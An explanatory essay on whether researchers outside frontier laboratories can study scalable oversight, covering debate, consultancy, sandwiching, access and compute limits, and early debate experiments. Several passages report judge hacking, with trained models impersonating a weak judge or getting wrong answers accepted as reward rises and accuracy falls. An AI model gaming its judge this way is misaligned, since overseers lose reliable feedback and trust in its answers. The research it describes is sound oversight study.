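# Whether academic researchers can study scalable oversight without access to frontier models

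## What an oversight experiment needs from its models

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks where the supervisor cannot reliably check the system's answers unaided. Companies train language models partly by having people or other models rate the answers, then adjusting the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If the raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one, this training rewards answers that look good to them, even when the answers are bad.

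A shopkeeper might ask an AI system to write the software for her online shop. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies people in roughly her position, who describe a program in ordinary language and cannot reliably check the code that comes back. She can see that the page loads and that a test order goes through, but not that the program stores her customers' card numbers unprotected, so training based on her approval would never penalise that fault. She could hire a programmer to check the code, but that only helps until AI systems write code that programmers cannot follow either.

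Most of the proposed remedies use capable models to help the weaker party, so testing them seems to require frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. These are usually held by companies that do not release the weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves). An outside researcher, who works at a university, at a non-profit or independently rather than in a frontier laboratory, can often prompt such a model but can seldom inspect or retrain it. How much that matters depends on the experiment, whose requirements are more specific than having the strongest model available.

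### The methods and their vocabulary

The judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether an answer is right. In the example above, it is the shopkeeper. Many experiments use a small language model as the judge because it costs less than people and lets researchers repeat the experiment quickly.

In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe five steps: both models see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, the judge picks a winner, and each model is trained to win at the other's expense. In their example, one model proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The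 traveller may not have thought of any of this, but she can now decide on a point she can check. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

Consultancy is the comparison condition for debate, in which a single model argues for one answer to the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it at New York University as a worst case of training on human approval, and had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the judge is in much the same position as anyone who questions a chatbot and then decides whether to accept its answer. Forcing the consultant to argue for wrong answers makes consultancy fairly easy for debate to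 beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) concedes this about its own results and also reports how well the judge does without help, which is a harder test for debate to pass.

Amplification means answering a hard question by splitting it into parts that weaker helpers can answer, then training a model on the combined result. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks that no single person can perform or judge. For instance, a person looking for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document would ask copies of a model about small portions of it and combine the replies into an answer. The model is then trained to give that answer in one step, and the process repeats with the improved model as the helper for harder questions.

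Sandwiching is an experimental design that can test any of these methods. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) from a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model's ability at a task falls between that of non-experts, who lack some skill or knowledge the task requires, and that of experts, who have all of it. The non-experts use the model to get as close as they can to the experts' accuracy, and the experts take no part until the end, when they check the result. In a test on medical advice, for example, people without medical training would have to get sound advice from a model without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

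### Four needs

An experiment needs debaters or assistants that can produce useful arguments, because otherwise a null result is hard to interpret. In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about a short story they had not read, with help from debaters who had. When people argued, many of them from the university's debate team, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 argued, judges were equally accurate after both. Debate may add nothing with models, or GPT-4 may have argued too poorly for it to help. Michael and colleagues also raise the possibility that GPT-4's prompt was too poor.

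*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives researchers a way to measure whether a model is useful in an oversight experiment. The work came from Palaestra Research and an independent co-author, not a university laboratory, and it relied on prompting existing models without training any. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge gave the verdict. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. The critic in those three pairings was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It was not clearly better in the other two, where the judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are few,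 but the finding suggests that a critic's strength relative to the judge matters more than its leaderboard rank.

That comparison assumes a capability gap, the difference in ability between the judge and the model being judged. Without one, the judge can work out the answer alone, and we learn little about oversight from the experiment. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant in five from the results on each of their two tasks because those participants did better unaided than the model did.

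The most common way to create an artificial gap is information asymmetry, where the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this method with the same kind of short story. A judge model was right 48% of the time with neither the story nor any help, 76% with debate but no story, and 92.5% with the full text. This gap is wide and easy to set up, but Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage weakens once the judge can see the passage. Part of the gain may therefore come from debaters delivering evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that the gap should come from several abilities, since a system far beyond us would presumably also reason better than we do.

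Pairing a strong model with a weak judge comes closer to that, but the gap between them is harder to measure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about science and technology. The judges ranged from GPT-5.2 down to models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run, inspect and modify their trained parameters. The researchers ranked the models by public benchmarks, a measure they call limited. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges, picked the true claim 93% of the time before it had read any debate, which leaves very little gap on that task. The size of the gap can also reverse a ranking of methods. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a protocol in which two models work towards an agreed answer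 beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones.

The task must not be saturated, meaning that the models must not already score so high that a method has no room to show an effect, and the experimenter must know the true answers. Few tasks meet both conditions for strong models. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks, found most of them either saturated or full of unreliable labels, and ended up with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A researcher with an easier task can handicap the model instead. Wells and colleagues limited their model's reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think the team did this to make the task hard enough, and they say it makes the experiment less realistic. Weak models have an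 advantage here because far more tasks are still hard for them.

Oversight experiments need questions with known answers, even though the problem they study concerns answers that nobody can check. The experimenter hides the known answers from the judge and uses them only for marking. Without them, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a judge had improved or had been misled by a more persuasive argument. As a result, experiments concentrate on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, where right and wrong are unusually clear.

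An experiment meant to support claims about training must also optimise the model enough for it to find the judge's weaknesses. Judge hacking means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. An inference-only experiment, which prompts existing models without changing their weights, shows how a judge handles arguments from models that haven't been trained against it. Kenton and colleagues stated in 2024 that such results are only a proxy, because the theoretical case for debate is about debaters that have been fully trained against the judge.

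Their 2026 work at Google DeepMind shows what the proxy can miss. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn a reward. A fixed, weaker judge provided the reward. Without a critic, the model began impersonating the judge in its answers, and did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Prompting the model before training would have given little warning of this.

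Judge hacking, in which a model learns to get wrong answers accepted, does not require a large model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic against fixed judges. In one run, the larger model added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Over 150 training steps under a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that were accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. In a control that based the reward on the true answers, the 1.5-billion model gained about 5 points, but the 0.5-billion model showed no clear gain, so the smaller model's failure to improve under a judge cannot be attributed to the judge alone.

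### What each kind of access allows

Outside researchers reach models in several ways, and each way serves some of these needs and leaves others unmet.

| Kind of access | What the researcher can do | Needs it can serve | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat subscription | Converse with a model by hand | Strong arguments; a gap, with people as judges | Large samples, controlled settings, training |
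| Programmable interface (API) | Send prompts by the thousand and pair any models on offer | Strong arguments; a gap of adjustable size; screening tasks for saturation | Changing or inspecting the weights |
| Fine-tuning service | Have the company adjust its model on supplied examples | As for an API, plus limited optimisation | Free choice of training method; inspection |
| Downloadable weights | Run, inspect, alter and train the model | All four, up to the strength of open-weight models and of the researcher's hardware | The strongest closed models |
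| Full training of a large model | Change every parameter against any reward | All four | Systems that do not exist yet |

Bowman and colleagues worked at Anthropic and used the company's own model, but they restricted participants to conversation, which a chat subscription also allows. They argue that a success under this restriction is nearly as good as evidence from the full design, because the person and the model have together produced reliable answers. A failure is less informative, since conversation rules out many strategies that might have worked.

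An API lets a program do the prompting, so researchers can collect samples large enough for statistics. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments from models this way and by running open-weight models. Researchers can also use an API to select among a model's outputs, which is a weak substitute for training. Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that a second model, standing in for the judge, rated most persuasive. With this selection, consultants misled judges more often, while debaters helped them. But selection can only pick from what a model already tends to write, so it is unlikely to find a trick that takes thousands of training steps to develop.

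A fine-tuning service goes further because it changes the model's weights. The company still holds those weights, decides which training methods to offer, and may refuse the researcher's data. Such a service is well suited to teaching a model to imitate winning speeches, but researchers can reward the model for beating their own judge only if the company supports that kind of training.

Downloadable weights remove those restrictions. Carro and colleagues could give GPT-5.2 and the other proprietary judges false beliefs only by writing them into the prompt, but in the open-weight judges they also altered the model's internal activity directly. Wang's training runs needed open weights too. Neither Carro's group nor Wang could repeat the 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, which used an in-house version of the model, a private set of problems and a private training algorithm, and adjusted every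 parameter. An outside group could obtain that experiment's judge, which was a publicly available model, but not the model it oversaw.

### Measuring how much a method recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study in which weak models supervised strong ones, introduced a measure that several later experiments share. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between a weak baseline and a ceiling trained on true answers that a method closes:

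PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

Suppose a small model answers 60% of exam questions correctly. A large model scores 80% when trained on the true answers, and 75% when trained with some new method on only the small model's answers. The method recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with the true answers.

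Studies that report the percentage of the gap recovered should also report the accuracies behind it. Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between a baseline of 72.63% and a ceiling of 77.30%. Accuracy with debate was 74.74%, a gain of just over 2 points. On a task closer to saturation, with a ceiling only a point above the baseline, half a point of noise could have produced a similar percentage. Baselines also differ between studies. Burns and colleagues start from the weak supervisor's own score, while Kenton and colleagues start from the strong model after training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable. Finding the ceiling also requires enough access to the strong model to train it on true answers.

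### Stand-ins inside the laboratories

Scalable oversight methods are meant for systems that would exceed their overseers across most skills at once. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that experiments on the problem were difficult because no such systems existed, which was as true for Anthropic as for any university. Laboratories therefore experiment on stand-ins too. Burns and colleagues use a small model in place of the human supervisor, and note that this set-up works with any pair of weak and strong models and does not require expensive state-of-the-art ones. They also acknowledge two ways it may make the results look too good. Strong models today may be bad at imitating weak models' mistakes, whereas future models could be very good at imitating human ones. Today's models have also been trained on a great deal of human-level work, which may make their abilities easier to draw out than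 superhuman ones would be.

Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and their trained model are similar in design and training data, unlike a person and a machine. They also observe that one generation of models may well judge the next, in which case the judge in the experiment would be close to a real overseer.

An outside researcher therefore has to decide which stand-ins are good enough for which claims. Judge hacking shows that a stand-in can be good enough for one claim but not another. Wang's small models reproduced the central pattern, in which approval rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell. They won approval with fluent solutions that contained a wrong sum, whereas the far larger model at Google DeepMind learned to impersonate its judge. The judges, problems and training methods also differed, so size may not be the reason, but a researcher who had seen only the small models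 would have had no reason to guard against impersonation.

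## What university researchers lack, and whether it matters

Even experiments on stand-in models need hardware, unless researchers pay a company for each prompt it runs. Language models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do very many calculations at once, and universities own few of them. In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a 2024 policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Klyman, Bao and colleagues reported that academics with access to GPUs typically had between one and eight. In the same week of 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 Nvidia H100s, the best GPUs at the time, and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000.

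Those figures are now out of date, and the brief argues for more public money, so stark comparisons help its case. A company like Meta also needs chips to run its products, not only for research. Klyman and colleagues cite an exception, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, which had more than 10,000 H100s open to academics. For oversight research, the range of one to eight is more useful than a university's total because it is closer to what a doctoral student can use.

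### What researchers say holds them back

A gap of a thousand to one may not matter if something else limits most research first. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) examines this question using a 2022 survey of researchers in the United States by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The survey drew on a list of 27,172 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, plus 3,894 people in industry. It received 123 partial responses and 410 complete ones, of which 67% came from academia and 29% from industry.

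Respondents picked the project that had been their biggest contribution to their field in the previous five years, and rated what had made it succeed. 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of computing power and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy computing power. A lack of data or researchers had led them to reject and abandon projects more often than a lack of computing power had. Shortages of researchers and of computing power had led them to revise projects partway through about equally often.

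Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most demanding projects, although academics had paid less. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one in this measure. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access.

This doesn't show that oversight researchers have enough computing power. The survey had no questions about safety research or access to particular models. The respondents worked in fields ranging from computer vision to robotics, and they answered before ChatGPT was released. Fewer than 2% of the people on the list responded, and they may not be typical of the whole list.

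Survey respondents who already used a lot of computing power worried most about not having enough, and the academics who used the most worried more than anyone else. Oversight researchers who train language models against a judge belong in this group. Those who only prompt models through an API probably don't, though the fees can still strain their budgets.

The answers are also hard to interpret because researchers choose projects they can finish. One respondent deliberately picked work that a lack of computing power would not block, and added that such areas held "several lifetimes worth of projects". Researchers who choose this way will seldom report rejecting a project for lack of GPUs, and 43% of respondents said they never had. Avoiding projects that need more computing power is fine for AI research as a whole, where one good topic may be as valuable as another, but it is more of a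 concern in scalable oversight, where some claims about training can only be tested by training models.

The finding about talent probably does apply to scalable oversight. Training two debaters against a judge takes engineers who can keep several models working together in one reinforcement-learning run, and companies pay such engineers far more than universities do. Klyman and colleagues put the average salary of an American computer science professor at $113,000 and the total pay of an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta at $335,000. They argue that better hardware also draws people to industry. In its summary of the survey, however, CSET reports that most academics did not cite computing resources as a major reason they might leave. It also warns that providing computing power on a large scale could widen existing inequalities, since the heaviest users may be the quickest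 to take it up.

### What kind of access the work needs

A researcher who needs to change a private model needs access from its owner, which more GPUs would not provide. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), a white paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, examines which permissions different kinds of safety research require and sorts access into five categories. The right-hand column of the table below applies these categories to oversight experiments.

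| Category | What it includes | A use in an oversight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sending prompts automatically; seeing how probable the model found each word; changing how it picks words | Running debates; reading a judge's confidence as well as its verdict |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on examples, by reinforcement learning, or towards a goal the researcher defines | Training debaters to win over a judge |
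| Inspecting | Looking at parameters and at the model's internal activity on a given input | Looking for signs that a debater is arguing for an answer it represents as false |
| Modifying | Changing parameters or internal activity while the model runs | Weakening or misleading a judge in a controlled way |
| Background information | Training data, earlier versions, and related models that differ in one respect, such as size | Varying the capability gap; checking whether the model has already seen the questions |

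Bucknall and Trager then looked at which models researchers had actually used. They collected 66 safety papers published since 2020, starting with the output of five companies and research groups and adding papers that cited it. Researchers at private firms wrote 37 of them, and 26 of those studied a model their own organisation had built. Academics wrote 18, of which ten used open models, five used an API and only one used a model built in-house.

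Nineteen of the papers concerned alignment, meaning work on making a model behave as its users want. All nineteen used an in-house or open model, none relied on an API, and almost three quarters fine-tuned a model. These figures can overstate what the experiments required, because a laboratory's researchers naturally use the laboratory's own model. For example, one of the nineteen is the sandwiching study by Bowman and colleagues, in which participants only talked to the model. Bucknall and Trager cite this study elsewhere in the white paper as an example of work that needs only basic sampling.

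The sample has other limits. It starts from laboratories, which biases it towards people with privileged access, and it ends in April 2023, before most of the experiments in which commercial models debate each other. It also excludes papers that are mainly philosophical or mainly about reinforcement-learning systems.

The twelve interviews in the white paper contain more about the research that never happened. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead. One wanted to study how models behave after fine-tuning, but companies did not offer the necessary access, and the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Others had studied behaviour that small models did not show, and found the models they could run on their own machines "completely inadequate". The best downloadable models were borderline and needed rented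 hardware.

Eight interviewees complained that they didn't know enough about the models they could access. One researcher had published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that assumed its developer had trained it on human ratings, and later learned that the developer had not. Not knowing how a model was trained can also mislead researchers running oversight experiments. If a debater saw the test questions in training, or a judge learned to favour a certain style of answer, the result may have little to do with debate.

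Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build research APIs that offer word probabilities, fine-tuning, sets of related models and more information about each model. They also wanted old versions to stay available, which matters a good deal for oversight because an experiment that uses a commercial model as a judge cannot be repeated exactly once the company withdraws that model. They did not expect such APIs to solve everything, since alignment research often needs human labour and several models working together, and an API provides neither. Companies also have reasons to limit access, including the risk of misuse, the chance that a rival could reconstruct the model, and legal trouble over training data.

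### How far behind the downloadable models are

Downloadable weights give a researcher nearly all of the permissions in the table, but the models are weaker. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

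The lag was around three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says it has widened slightly since. It also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven for cyber security, both measured in autumn 2026. Another comparison, across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate for a new task.

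Either figure is short for academic work, where a project can easily take a year. Experiments done inside AI laboratories may therefore depend less on privileged access than they seem to. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores 140.4 on Epoch AI's index. The July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap, and the in-house model may have differed from the public one. Still, a university attempting something similar could have downloaded a model of roughly the right strength a year earlier.

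Running Qwen3-235B would have been harder than downloading it. The model has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion of them for any one word, which reduces computation but not memory, because all of them must be loaded. At the usual two bytes each, the parameters take up 470 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold the model with almost no room left, but in practice a group would want eight, the top of the range Klyman and colleagues gave for a typical academic. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would reduce the total to about 118 gigabytes, which would fit on two H100s, but it could lower the quality of the model's output.

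Training takes much more memory. Adjusting every parameter by the standard method requires roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also stores the direction of each change and a running record of earlier changes. For this model, that is about 3,760 gigabytes, or 47 H100s, before counting the text being processed or the judge. A single project would occupy nearly a sixth of the cluster that Princeton announced. A group can avoid most of this memory use by freezing the model and training a small set of added parameters, but it then has to show that the shortcut did not change the result.

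Smaller open-weight models are the practical choice. A 31-billion-parameter model such as Google's Gemma 4 needs 62 gigabytes of memory to run and about 500 to train in full, which could just fit on eight H100s. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A university group that only needs to run models may therefore be a few months behind, or a year if it has one consumer card. A group that wants to train them has to use smaller models, which puts it further behind.

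### Does safety research need the frontier?

How much this lag matters depends on whether the important findings come only from the strongest models. Several laboratories were founded on the view that they do, or use it to justify their work. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* in 2023 that it exists in large part because it considers safety research on frontier systems necessary. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote the same year that his company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. On this view, some dangers, such as deliberate deception, appear only in very capable systems, and some remedies work only in those systems. Debate might be one of these remedies, since it depends on models that argue well.

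Critics answer that theory and modest models are enough for most of the important work. They add that the claim that researchers need frontier models is convenient for companies that want to build stronger systems anyway. If the critics are right, progress in capabilities mainly brings new dangers, and slowing it would give safety researchers time to catch up.

The two positions lead to different predictions about what researchers have published. If safety research needs access to frontier models, its results should appear soon after the capabilities they concern, and mostly come from frontier laboratories working on closed models. If it does not, results should often appear years later, and many should come from universities and non-profits using open models.

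In 2026, a writer on a research forum tried to check this using 521 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field. A language model read them all and scored 477 of them on how much their main results depended on frontier models.

| Score | Meaning | All scored work | Most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | The result needed no AI model, or weaker models were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
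| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the central result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | The result could not have been obtained without the frontier | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Only 13 of the 477 papers received a 4. Stronger models still often helped, particularly in highly cited papers. Frontier laboratories contributed to 36% of the papers whose origin was known, and to 52% of the highly cited ones. Papers using only open models made up 26% of the total but 13% of the highly cited group. Most of the highly cited papers that used models combined open and closed ones. That is moderately good news for universities, since researchers can do this with an API account and a few downloads.

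The writer counted scalable oversight among the fields that depend more on capabilities, but only research on evaluations and benchmarks had a median score of 3. Papers scoring 4 were most common, at 8.9%, in research on controlling and monitoring models that might work against their overseers, where a model too weak to subvert anything makes a poor test.

I would not rely heavily on the 2.7%. The language model could give a 4 only if the paper contained evidence that weaker models would not have worked, and few researchers run an experiment on weaker models just to show that it fails. Papers without such evidence tended to score lower. The writer checked ten scores by hand and agreed with five. All the disagreements were by a single step and none involved a 4, so we have no measure of how accurate the 4s are. But when the writer scored a sample of 100 papers with instructions deliberately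 slanted towards finding dependence, only five received a 4. The claim that dependence is rare in published work therefore seems fairly reliable. The split between 2s and 3s is much less reliable, and shifted by about ten percentage points with the instructions.

A more serious problem is that the record contains only research that somebody managed to do. The projects that Bucknall and Trager's interviewees dropped for lack of access left no papers. If every project outside the laboratories that needed a frontier model had failed at the start, the record would look much the same as if nobody had needed one. The record also omits work that laboratories keep private, which is probably the most dependent on frontier models. The writer also did not test the prediction about timing, which would have required measuring the delay between each capability and the related safety result.

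A study can also need a laboratory's resources without needing a frontier model. The 2026 training experiment at Google DeepMind used a model well short of that year's best, so it would probably score no more than a 3, yet few universities could have afforded anything like it. The scores cover only how capable a model has to be, but an outside researcher also has to consider who can train it and what that costs.

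The scores are even weaker evidence about a pause in AI development, because each paper was compared with the frontier of its own time. A model that counted as ordinary in 2025 could have been among the best in the world two years earlier, and research that uses it still depends on someone having built it. The share of work scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88% in 2019–2022 to 61% in 2023, around the time capable chat models became widely available, and has barely moved since. Researchers may not need the newest model, but many have clearly benefited from progress that others paid for.

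### Work that may have to stay in laboratories

Some studies need a series of models that were trained alike and differ only in size. For example, when a researcher measures how much supervision a method requires as models grow, a change in the result might otherwise come from the training data or some other difference between the models. Both the alignment and the evaluation papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample made heavy use of such model families.

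Open model families have tended to be inadequate for scaling studies of this kind. Pythia, a series made for research, is well standardised, but even its largest models are too weak for many oversight tasks. Meta's Llama 3 included much stronger models, but only about three were trained in a comparable way. Some safety researchers have concluded that laboratories might have to do these studies themselves. Newer open families may have eased the shortage, but a family that comes close to the frontier will still include models too large for most universities to train.

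Training models by debate is also a poor fit for universities. It requires fairly strong models, a lot of computing power and software that can train several models at once, and money spent on it will produce fewer papers than money spent on prompting. People who want academics to try anyway concede all this, but they argue that universities and non-profits together are so much larger than the frontier laboratories' safety teams that it would be wasteful if none of them worked on the problem.

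Others doubt that such work needs special support. If debate gave models better feedback, they argue, the many academics who try to make models more useful would adopt it unprompted. Supporters reply that debate probably works only once many small design decisions are right, and that testing each one requires another expensive training run. Researchers with no particular interest in safety could reasonably give up long before that. Nobody has settled this question, which bears directly on whether a university group should use its few GPUs for this work.

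How much the lack of frontier access matters also depends on what has been holding debate back. Some researchers working on debate have suspected that the main obstacle is that models are not yet good enough at arguing. If so, outside researchers need only wait some months for an open-weight model that is good enough. If the obstacle is instead the cost of training several models together, a better open-weight model will not remove it, and may well be larger and more expensive to train.

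## People and toy models in the debaters' place

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in 2018. Models were still far worse than people at open-ended conversation, so the three researchers tried the idea with a debate that used no language.

### A debate about handwritten digits

The debate was about small images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard machine learning dataset. The judge was a small neural network trained to identify the digit from only six of the image's lit pixels, picked at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time.

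In each game, two players saw the full image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and neither could change its claim. They took turns revealing one lit pixel each until the judge had six, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With only four pixels, the judge alone was right 48.2% of the time, but the honest player won on 85.2% of the images.

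The players were a search program rather than trained models. The program chose each pixel by playing out 10,000 continuations of the game and checking how the judge would respond. For every image it tried all nine possible lies, and the liar won if any of them worked. The results therefore come close to what perfect debaters would achieve against this judge. The judge's design came from a software tutorial, and a university laboratory could have run the whole experiment.

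The honest player won much more often when the claims were fixed in advance. In a second version, the liar made no claim and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the liar's claim is fixed, the honest player can choose pixels that contradict it. Against the claim that a 7 is a 1, for example, it can reveal pixels from the horizontal bar.

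The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only lit pixels. The best evidence against an 8 would often be a dark pixel where an 8 has a stroke, which the honest player could not show.

The game leaves out most of what makes debate hard. A player can choose pixels misleadingly but can't reveal a false one, and the judge has no prejudices and never loses track of the argument. The players' only advantage is that they have more information than the judge, which Irving and colleagues chose as a substitute for debaters that think better than the judge.

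### People in every role

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game in words. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see, and each debater could reveal one pixel. For example, the honest debater might point to the cat's green eye, and the liar might reply that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater could then answer that grass would leave green above or below that spot too. The dispute narrows until a single pixel can settle it, and the honest debater reveals that pixel. The honest side usually won, but the games were informal and nobody published a count.

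In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed a research programme with people in the debaters' place. Whether debate works depends partly on the debaters and partly on the person judging them. Irving and Askell argued that research on the judge need not wait for better models, because two people can debate in front of a third in a social science experiment that involves no machine learning.

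Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument she couldn't have produced herself would reach answers beyond her unaided ability, but if she likes having her prejudices confirmed, a debater who wants to win would confirm them. They suspected there was a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm, and they did not know whether people are above it. They hoped that selection and training might produce unusually good judges, as these methods had produced unusually good forecasters of world events.

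Irving and Askell wanted these experiments run by people who understood human reasoning and could design careful studies, from fields such as experimental psychology, economics, political science and law, because they did not think a background in machine learning was enough. In *AI safety needs social scientists*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, they wrote that the company, where the project began, was hiring full-time social scientists for it. At least one reader has since complained that the title is too broad, because the work suits a very small number of quantitative cognitive scientists with doctorates. Still, universities employ far more people of this kind than AI companies do.

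The paper also lists conditions for a good task. Besides a known answer and a gap between debaters and judge, the task needs a plausible false answer and at least some facts that the judge can check. Neither debater should be able to write out a complete proof within the debate, since the opponent would then have nothing to add. There should also be no "tells", which are signs of lying that people give off but a machine might not.

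The photograph game fails this last condition. A judge can ask each debater to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, and a person inventing details will struggle. Irving and Askell thought this could make honesty look stronger than it is, and they held back from a full experiment.

They also tried a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. In one, the judge sided with the liar because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. For the next debate they let a judge ask questions along the way.

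### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

Experts are expensive, and many have little practice at telling a consistent lie. Researchers at New York University found a cheaper kind of expert, a person who has read a story that the judge has not. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) had already provided multiple-choice questions on English texts averaging about 5,000 tokens, most of them science fiction stories. The question writers had read the whole text. People who had to answer quickly could answer only half of the questions, so skimming is often not enough. People with enough time scored 93.5%, against 55.4% for the models tested. General knowledge is little help to a judge because the stories are invented.

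For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers. For each of these questions, one writer defended the right answer and another defended a tempting wrong one, each in at most 500 characters and with up to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong. At the reported rates, the 2,944 arguments in the published collection would have cost between $5,000 and $6,000.

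The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to search the story and choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw both writers' quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. On one group of questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. On the two other groups, adding the arguments to the quotations also lowered accuracy, by 2.8 and 4.6 points. Parrish and colleagues concluded that quotations helped and arguments had no clear effect. In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, at least after a while, because they didn't trust them.

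One explanation was that the writers had not answered each other, since a lie is easier to maintain when nobody replies to it. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), therefore added a round of counter-arguments. It also selected judges more carefully, keeping the better half of 32 people from a pilot. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could decline to answer if they were unsure.

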